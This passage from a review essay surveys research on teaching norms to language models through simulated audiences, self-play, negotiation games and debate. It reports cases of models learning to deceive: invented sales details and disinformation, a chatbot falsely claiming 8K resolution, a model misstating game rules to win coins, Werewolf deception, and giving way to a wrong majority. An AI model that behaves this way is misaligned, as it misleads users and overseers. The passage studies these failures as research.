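MATRIX uses no rating scale and no outside judge during training, so nothing outside the model fixes its norms. They come from what the model learned about right and wrong in its initial training. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the scenes activate knowledge the model already has. The simulated bank clerk can react with horror, but the model generates her views and she does not help decide the final answer. Her reaction may not even change the model's criticism. In the bank example, the model criticizes the robber's first move, then repeats the same sentence word for word after the clerk reacts with shock.

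Piaget's remedy for egocentrism was a partner who really has a different point of view. MATRIX makes a model consider other points of view without giving it such a partner. This may still be useful, since thinking about who will get hurt is a good habit even when done alone. But neither system lets the model being trained negotiate a rule with anybody.

### Companions who reward something else

If the rating scale determines which norm a model learns, the same kind of training should teach bad norms when simulated companions reward them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that it generally does. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. The audience explained what it thought of two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning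 messages.

The trained models won more often but became less honest in most cases. Harmful content rose in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. These rates are low, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. But real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them 56 per cent of the time, so the temptation to train models this way exists outside the simulation.

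El and Zou also trained models to predict the audience's reasons as well as its choices. These models were somewhat more competitive than those trained on choices alone and, on average, behaved about as badly. Children seem to benefit from having to answer a partner's reasoning, but a model trained on the reasons of an audience that wants to be excited mostly learns how to excite that audience.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who could not see all the products' features for themselves. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning that they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shoppers saw a simulation of how the purchase had turned out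 before rating the advice, the chatbot learned to admit that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues trained the models only on shopping, but those that learned from hindsight also improved on general tests of truthfulness, flattery and privacy, while those that learned from immediate ratings got worse. The simulated outcomes need not be accurate for this to work, as long as the chatbot's sales talk cannot influence them. The shopper is still a judge rather than a companion, and the models improved because that judge had better information.

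*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to MATRIX. It predicts chains of events that might follow if people acted on an answer, picks out affected groups such as small business owners, and generates each group's concerns. The model revises its answer to address them and can then train on the revision. When a user asked for software to recognise an emissions test and adjust a car's engine, the model first helped, then advised against it after the simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry. Sun and colleagues had removed names and dates, but the request matches the Volkswagen scandal so closely that the model may simply have recognised it.

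When the model used the simulation to revise its answers, it beat a version of multi-agent debate in 92 per cent of comparisons on short, direct requests for harmful help. It won 54 per cent and lost 25 per cent on a set that often hides the request in a long story, where a simulator that fails to identify the request will predict the wrong consequences.

In a more recent system, the model being trained takes part in the exchange. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, give a model conversational comments on its answer, let it try again, and train it on both attempts so that it later needs no comments. The comments are like those a friend might make about why a remark hurt. But the aim is to imitate people convincingly, which may require bad manners. The method improved the model's average score on tests of such imitation by 36 per cent.

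### What happens when the company changes?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues reported whether their models kept their norms through later training for another purpose. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study that question with a mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization*. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice in each kind of situation, and chooses in roughly those proportions. If the rewards reflect human judgments, they call the process *socialization*.

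Suppose the agent starts with a count of one for each choice, and people then reward good conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. The agent now follows the rule 91 times out of 102, or 89 per cent of the time. If developers next train it in a setting that rewards only the task, it takes 80 such experiences to bring this down to 50 per cent. With ten times as much socialization beforehand, it takes 800, so the training needed to undo the norm grows in proportion to the training that instilled it. But in the first case, the first 20 experiences raise the rate of violations from 11 to 25 per cent, so the agent can start to misbehave fairly often while it still mostly follows the rule.

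Brennan and colleagues also show that a learner with limited memory loses its norms more easily, and that a badly designed environment socializes an agent just as effectively as a good one. El and Zou's audience is an example of a badly designed environment. Experiments with small neural networks illustrated the effects of memory and of the training target, but Brennan and colleagues have only proposed the equivalent experiment with language models. Language models do not keep an explicit count of rewards, so the numbers above don't measure how quickly one would change.

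### Social life from the first word of training

Both Sandbox and MATRIX add norms to a model that has already learned most of what it knows. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that this is too late. They compare the usual practice to putting "lipstick on a pig" and want values to be present from the start of *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their proposal, published in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2026, is an opinion piece and contains no experiment.

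Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". For example, the model would learn from an account of somebody reading *Moby Dick* rather than from the novel alone. Simple material would come before difficult material, as it does at school. Facts would arrive through conversations in which the "I" is a student, a peer or a member of a family. They argue that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part in relationships, and that learning knowledge and values together will make it harder for a model to use one without the other.

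In the proposal's sample of social interaction, a grandfather tells a child that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the child replies that this makes sense. This is close to a textbook case of unilateral respect, because the adult supplies both the rule and the reason and the child agrees at once. A playmate might have asked about the boy who is kind to everyone and still gets pushed off the swing. The proposal allows for conversations with peers, so it could include an exchange like that.

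A more basic limitation of scripted peers is that a model trained to predict their dialogue gets no response to what it would have said itself. This may matter, since *NormGym* (2026), a test of how model agents learn unfamiliar norms, found that they learned from their own violations and not from watching other agents. The script's values would also come from an existing model rather than from peers. Aydin and colleagues suggest that this model, given its values in the usual way, should rewrite the whole corpus and be the new model's only source of text. The new model would then be exposed to even fewer other views than Alpaca was. They hope that it will hold these values more firmly than the existing model does.

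Some experimental evidence supports one part of this idea, that first-person text can change more than a model's style, at least when researchers fine-tune a finished model on it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes fine-tuning ten open models on short replies in which a speaker tells a counsellor what went through their mind in an everyday situation. The models picked up the beliefs behind the replies, such as the belief that one is lovable.

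The larger claim that early values are hard to remove depends on how a language model forgets. Brennan and colleagues model one learner that keeps a count of everything and another with limited memory. If a language model resembles the first, pre-training is the best place to teach a norm, because it supplies by far the most experience and later training would take longest to outweigh it. If it resembles the second, it loses its earliest lessons first.

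## Self-play in negotiations and games

In *self-play*, a model interacts with copies of itself, and training changes it according to how the interaction turned out. In the simulated society that Liu and colleagues built, by contrast, the model that learned the norms never joined the discussion. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine who wins. A negotiation has no such built-in score, so researchers have to choose one. In the experiments so far, that choice seems to have shaped the models' conduct more than the presence of a partner has.

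### Seven turns to agree

Piaget's children had to find terms that both sides would accept. The nearest experiment with language models is *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), which paired Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with a copy of itself. In each conversation, the two copies took on opposed personas drawn from a set of 25 pairs, such as one who wants to keep costs down and one who wants the best quality. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for them to argue about. In one, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients. In another, a colleague keeps taking credit for the team's shared ideas.

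Each dilemma goes through the same steps:

1. The two copies exchange proposals. Their instructions tell them to stay true to their own personas, to allow for what the other side seems to want, and to promote an ideal called *Collective Agency*.
2. After each turn, which consists of one message from each copy, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have settled on one concrete plan. They have seven turns to get there.
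3. If they succeed, the first copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores the write-up from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they fail, the score is zero.
4. The researchers run the same negotiation eight times and train the first copy on the results. The second copy stays fixed during the talks, but the next round of training starts with a fresh copy of the improved model.

Collective Agency combines the aims of knowledge, benevolence, the power to carry out one's intentions, and the vitality to keep adapting and growing. Only the write-up gets a score, but the researchers used that score to train the model on the words of the negotiation that led to it, because they wanted a better negotiator rather than a better summariser.

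The training method, *group relative policy optimization*, compares each dialogue with the model's other attempts at the same dilemma:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose six of the eight dialogues score 4 and the other two fail and score 0. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training makes a dialogue's words more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, so each failure has three times the weight of each success. If all eight dialogues had scored 4, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If the other seven had scored 5, a dialogue that scored 4 would have a negative advantage.

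A failed negotiation scores zero, so a copy that ignores its partner loses its reward. Sandbox and MATRIX had no such penalty. But an agent that holds out against a bad plan for good reasons also gets zero. During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may just mean premature compromise.

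### What practice in negotiating improved

The researchers compared the negotiator with the original model and with a solo version trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions without a partner. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, chose between pairs of answers, and the win rates exclude cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for answers generated by always taking the most probable next word, and the second is for answers generated with some randomness.

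| Comparison (win rate of the first model) | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiator against solo version | 67.7%, 72.8% | 49.1%, 51.4% | 38.4%, 40.4% |
| Negotiator against original | 57.1%, 63.0% | 59.4%, 62.2% | 51.8%, 63.4% |
| Solo version against original | 39.8%, 41.8% | 62.6%, 58.0% | 68.9%, 68.7% |

Solo training made the model worse at resolving conflicts. Its proposals fitted the ideal both models were trained for, but were often impractical. The model trained through negotiation avoided this problem and was clearly better at finding a settlement, but on open questions it fitted the ideal less well than the solo model did. Each model did best on the kind of question it had practised, so there is little evidence that negotiating improves a model's values in new situations.

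In one sample dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. The negotiator recommended guiding the client towards confessing to the authorities, and claimed that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". It doesn't, since the client may refuse, which would leave the therapist with the original dilemma. GPT-5.2, the judge, still preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for promising too confidently that the innocent person would go free.

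Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from having a partner. The solo version also trained without the dilemmas or the opposed personas, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test these ingredients separately. A solo model that had practised on the same 1,100 dilemmas might have done just as well. The researchers also did not test the model under pressure, for instance with a user who insists or a negotiating partner who lies, though that would be the obvious test for a model whose training punished every failure to agree.

 

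This is still the most peer-like training so far by the three questions put to every method. Neither copy can impose a plan on the other, and each has to take some account of the other's objections. But the judge's scoring scale fixes the values, so while the copies can agree on what to do with the ventilator, they can't reject Collective Agency as the ideal or remove power from it.

### A penalty for betrayal

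Both negotiators lose if the talks fail, so they have a common interest. But in many dealings between equals, one side can gain by cheating the other. The standard model of this is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

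A researcher who trains a model on this game has to decide what counts toward the reward. The table gives the reward for cooperating, followed by the reward for defecting, under three possible rules.

| What the reward counts | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own points | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Own points, minus 3 for defecting on a cooperator | 3 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
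| Both players' points added together | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 |

Under the first rule, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two self-interested learners end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. The penalty in the second rule makes mutual cooperation stable, because betraying a cooperator now earns 1 point, while cooperating with one earns 3. Mutual defection is also stable, because the penalty doesn't apply when both players defect and switching to cooperation alone would earn less. Defecting earns 1 point either way, while cooperating earns an average of 3 points times the chance that the partner cooperates, so cooperation is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in three. A larger penalty would lower this threshold but could never remove it, so two copies that begin by distrusting each other can keep defecting indefinitely.

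The third rule makes cooperation the best choice in every case, even against a partner who always defects, so a model that learns it thoroughly is easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge (2025)* cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could leave them open to exploitation by self-interested agents.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and with moral rewards of this sort. Their penalty was also 3 points, but it applied when the model defected on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. A player can follow this rule because it doesn't require knowing the partner's current move. The model trained on its own points plus the penalty cooperated and defected about equally often overall, but it avoided defecting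 on partners who had just cooperated, so it had learned something narrower than cooperating in general.

Tennant and colleagues also found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. This is useful for repairing selfish models, but it also shows how readily a change of reward can replace one norm with another. The method does not guarantee that the new norm will be better.

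Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other games. However, the model trained on the players' combined points had learned to always cooperate, which maximises the total in the prisoner's dilemma but not necessarily in other games. Swapping the labels of the two actions also affected the transfer, so the models may partly have learned which label to pick. *MoralReason (2025)* objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model had acquired a general moral framework. A better test would be a situation that does not look like a game, such as a request to quietly drop a supplier who has always delivered on time.

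### Self-play without a penalty

Language models start these games with a good deal of human-like cooperativeness from their earlier training, but this protects them only briefly from the selfish logic of the first rule. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play three games against themselves, with each player's own points as its reward. Every model became greedy in every game.

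The researchers had the models play a prisoner's dilemma in which defection earned 5 points instead of 4. They labelled the two actions A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not simply repeat what they had read about it. All the models did better than constant defection at first, then drifted towards it.

They also devised Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and every coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand but only 1 point to the other. The players send each other one message and then claim coins simultaneously. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. The pair does best if both are honest about their hands and the player with the winning hand takes every coin. Winning hands even out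 over time, so each player then averages 50 points a round. If both always claim all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points.

After ordinary self-play, the Qwen models averaged exactly 27.5. They still told each other the truth about their hands, but claimed all the coins anyway. The training had eroded the norm of generosity but left the norm of honesty mostly intact, perhaps because lying to an equally greedy copy gains nothing.

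The honesty did not carry over when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The model learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, set to limited reasoning, accepted this. A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, had much the same result. Lying was not rewarded in itself, but the reward was based only on coins and the opponent was gullible.

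Agents trained under the third rule, which adds the two players' points together, averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against the greedy agents, they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6.

### Paying a partner back

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators and cannot easily be cheated, so they adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. It changes how much credit a move receives in training:

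credit = A(own) + β × γ × A(partner) × H

A(own) is how much better the model did after the move than in comparable games, and A(partner) is the same quantity for its partner. H is the sum of the model's A(own) values from earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted more heavily, and β and γ are constants. Suppose β × γ is 1, and a generous offer leaves the model 1 point worse off and its partner 2 points better off. If the earlier rounds went well for the model and H is 2, the credit is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, so training makes such offers more probable. If they went badly and H is −2, the credit is −1 + (−2) × 2 = −5, so training makes them less probable.

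Qwen models that trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents they lost only slightly, scoring 26.2 points to the opponent's 30.0. In one game, an agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own and returned to cooperation once its opponent did. Piaget's ten-year-olds thought this kind of hitting back was basic fairness. The agents also took some advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally, scoring 44.9 points to the partner's 37.1.

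In one of the few experiments that test a norm against a new partner, Piche and colleagues froze a trained agent and trained a new, purely self-interested learner against it. Unlike the learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, this one found no way to exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate. An agent with a firm norm can therefore lead a self-interested one to cooperate. The experiment could not show whether the agent would keep its norm under further training, because it was frozen. When β was set to zero, which turns the method back into ordinary self-play, every run from the original model ended in greedy play. An agent that had already learned to reciprocate might take longer to become greedy, but nobody tested this.

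In about half of the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. Without those older versions, agents in a second bargaining game fell back to roughly the greedy level, apparently because they had adapted too closely to their latest versions. Playing against older versions did not help without the extra term in the formula.

The method is also fragile. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, produced malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Instructions alone were a poor substitute for training. An untrained model told to copy its partner's last move did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two bargaining games.

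### One model in every seat

When a game is played for coins, it is easy to tell who did well. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to open conversation instead, with a single model playing every participant. In each turn, the model writes a message for each participant, and all participants see all the messages before the next turn. The model is rewarded at the end of the conversation.

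Jiang and colleagues first used SOTOPIA, a collection of social scenes in which two characters have different goals and each has a secret. For example, a shopkeeper might want $2.00 a pound for apples when the customer wants to pay $1.50. GPT-5 scored each participant on seven criteria, including whether they had achieved their goal, maintained the relationship and followed social rules. The researchers then had the trained model, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, hold 100 conversations with the version from before training.

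The trained model improved moderately on the criteria it was trained for and more on some it wasn't, especially willingness to compromise. For example, it offered the apples at $1.80 if the customer would buy in bulk. The researchers conclude that collaborative behaviour can emerge without direct supervision, even between characters with competing goals. But the reward already gave points for a good relationship and for partly achieving a goal, so compromising was a good way to earn reward. An OpenAI model also produced both the reward and the final scores, so both may have favoured the same style of conversation.

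One of the new criteria gave credit for using promises to secure cooperation. In the model's sample, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises the other a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. SOTOPIA scores the conversation when it ends, so the character never has to keep the promise. Piaget's children discovered that truthfulness matters because they would meet the same playmates again, and the marble players in Göckeritz and colleagues' experiment came back the next day. A model whose conversations always end before a promise falls due can learn to make promises without learning to keep them.

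The second setting was Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to survive while the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and players on the losing side 0, with a discount for those who were eliminated early. The trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55 to 72 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues also counted what players did, and compared those who survived with those who didn't:

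| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves hiding their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves manipulating the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves supporting each other | 41% | 32% |
| Villagers protecting players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villagers recognising deception | 51% | 34% |

These figures show that deception is correlated with survival. They don't show how much training increased deception, because they compare two groups of players rather than the model before and after training. Lying in Werewolf isn't a moral failing, since all the players have agreed to it. The worry is that a model that has practised lying in the game might also lie outside it. Jiang and colleagues did not test the Werewolf model's honesty in other settings.

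Rewards at the end of a conversation can also reinforce nonsense, because one team wins every game of Werewolf, however badly it plays. Small models started repeating the instructions or mixing languages and still collected points. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the model on good examples, some from expert human players. They then had GPT-5 check every message and withhold credit from poor ones, and they stopped the training when the problem became too severe. Training failed without these measures, so the social skills did not come from self-play alone.

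In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) also found that models do not reliably learn such games from wins and losses, because the final result gives too little information about which remarks helped. Their models improved when they also rewarded the models for reading other players correctly and influencing them, and people rated these models as more persuasive and more socially useful. These skills are useful both for companionship and for deceiving people.

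### Competing for an audience

The rules of Werewolf permit lying, but El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful while competing for a simulated audience. This is also a kind of self-play, because the same model wrote both competing messages. The models still generally became less honest, and their success figures improved only a little.

The table covers the models that learned to predict the audience's reasons as well as its choices. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

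| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misconduct before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitches: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitches: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%. Populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%. Populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
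| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%. Encouraging harm: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%. Encouraging harm: 1.0% to 1.4% |

The paper's own summary is more dramatic, pairing a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, it pairs 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour. The success figures are percentage points above an even split, whereas the misconduct figures are relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. Only the social media figures describe a single trained model, since the sales figures come from two training methods and the election figures from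 two different models.

The size of the effect varies widely. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, so the rise in Qwen's misleading pitches amounts to about four more, and its sales barely improved. Its social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4o classified the messages, and its labels mostly matched human checks on a sample of 100, though it missed some of the harmful encouragement.

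Many of the falsehoods were small. A trained model invented "soft and flexible silicone" for a watch case whose description gave no material. It reported 80 dead in a bombing in Pakistan that had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model had called one candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model said the candidate opposed the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Populism of this kind is the most debatable entry in the table because, as El and Zou accept, it can express what voters think. The other cases have a simpler explanation. The simulated customers had no independent way to check the messages they judged, so an invented detail could only help.

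Results were more mixed with a second audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories. The models again won more often. On average, populism rose by 19 per cent and misleading pitches by 18 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and the encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competing for this sort of approval therefore often leads to misconduct, but not always, and the kind of misconduct depends partly on the audience.

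Theoretical work on self-play makes the same dependence explicit. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which a model improves by competing with other versions of itself for a judge's preference, as well as games between an attacker and a defender. In the simplest case, training aims for an *equilibrium*, a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Cai and colleagues call such a model aligned, in the limited sense that no other model does better under the given measure of preference. If that measure reflects the preferences of an audience that rewards invented casualty figures, a model that invents them could meet the definition.

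A model provider's rules can limit how developers use such an audience. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

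## Debate between models

Sellers in El and Zou's experiment could invent details without anyone challenging them. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to do so.

Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures. In one, two models compete to convince a judge. In the other, several models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. Most experiments with either procedure measure whether the answers are factually correct, so they provide only indirect evidence about norms.

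### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the competitive kind as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The game has five steps:

1. Two agents, which can be copies of one model, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
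4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but each agent has a reason to mention whatever weakens the other's case.

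The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, each agent does best by telling the truth. Suppose, for example, that Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a billion, which the judge cannot check. Bob makes her give separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of them must also be false, and Bob picks that half. After about 30 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

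Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. It correctly identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest agent and a liar each chose three. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy was 74.4 per cent.

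Irving and colleagues also list many ways debate could fail. Judges may favour whatever they already believe. Training may cycle, because two honest agents can forget how to expose lies, and a liar then wins for a while. Another danger is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake that nobody can efficiently find. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the honest debater can then only guess where the mistake is. Irving and colleagues were especially unsure about moral questions. They thought a person could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would correct anyone's mistaken moral sentiment.

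The original debate proposal included a penalty for dishonesty. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge was supposed to vote automatically against any debater caught lying by the opponent. The 2023 paper's experiments did not use this rule.

By the three questions applied to every method, debate is a contest between equals under a judge's authority. The agents have the same standing and a strong incentive to answer each other, but only the judge's verdict counts. They also risk losing if they learn from each other. If Alice argues for Alaska, hears the case for Bali and decides that Hawaii would be better still, she should lose because she has abandoned Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unnatural in a human discussion.

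### Does practice at winning help the judge?

In early experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results with language models. Their debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote, including quotations that a program had checked. For comparison, they also had a single expert argue for one answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

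| Help available to the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A lone expert | 54% | 78% |
| Two experts in debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 arguments at a time and having another model pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive experts arguing alone made it less accurate.

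Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a small Llama model to debate itself about similar stories. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the speaker's side. This training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a lone expert to persuade brought no such gain. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, while the trained lone experts mostly repeated themselves.

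The debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Across the stages of training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with a lone expert and 72 per cent when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two lone experts with opposite answers. Its accuracy rose to 75 per cent when it saw both experts' speeches together, although neither expert had seen the other's, and to 77 per cent with a real debate. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, did just as well as two-turn debates. So the judge mainly benefited from seeing the evidence for both sides, whereas children seemed to benefit from having to deal with a partner's objections.

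These results may not extend to norms. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that without such a gap in information, debate is not significantly better than asking the judge directly. Most moral dilemmas have no such gap, because everyone has the same facts and disagrees about how to act on them.

Second, Irving and colleagues let both agents argue for the truth, but these experiments always assigned one debater a wrong answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues' model therefore practised arguing for falsehoods as often as for truths. It learned to support its claims with quotations, a useful norm of argument, but the training gave it no particular incentive to become more honest.

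### Debating until everyone agrees

The cooperative kind of debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of a model answer a question separately.
2. Each copy receives the others' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
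3. The copies repeat the second step for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies and two rounds.
4. The answer on which the copies agree becomes the group's answer. Many later studies take a majority vote if they still differ.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed a total of 225 gems, while the other worked out the correct total of 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it also answered 595.

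Debate raised ChatGPT's accuracy on arithmetic from 67 to 82 per cent, while a majority vote without debate reached only 69. On school mathematics, a single copy scored 77 per cent, a vote 81 and debate 85. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

This is closer to Piaget's exchange among equals than the contest is. There is no judge, and the copies don't have to defend an assigned side or face a penalty for changing their minds. But a copy also loses nothing by ignoring the others, or by agreeing before it has understood them. By contrast, the two negotiators that Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained lost their reward if they failed to reach an agreement. The copies also work on questions with fixed answers, so they have no rule to make or change.

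### Giving way to the majority

Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather "agreeable", and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that this agreeableness can make debate worse than no debate. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and had each group debate questions of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics for two rounds. They ran each test five times on 100 questions. The table shows majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten groups.

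| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

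All ten groups did worse on common sense after debate, although several of the drops are too small to distinguish from chance. Results in mathematics often improved, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than a judgment about what is most plausible. Overall, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to do so when no other agent in the group shared their answer, and some that kept their answer in the first round changed it in the second.

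Wynn and colleagues asked whether the models were being sycophantic towards each other, as they are towards users. They told the models that they would receive a payoff for correct answers and should maximise it. The instruction did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. However, the payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment does not show what would happen if training rewarded models for resisting a bad argument.

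In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and, by the third round, had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9 per cent). *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when groups that began with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer on 73 to 83 per cent of questions, depending on the model. This can be reasonable, since two agents who agree are usually more likely to be right than one who doesn't. But the majority often prevailed when it was wrong too. In debates of up to twelve rounds, agreement kept spreading while fewer and fewer agents changed their answers.

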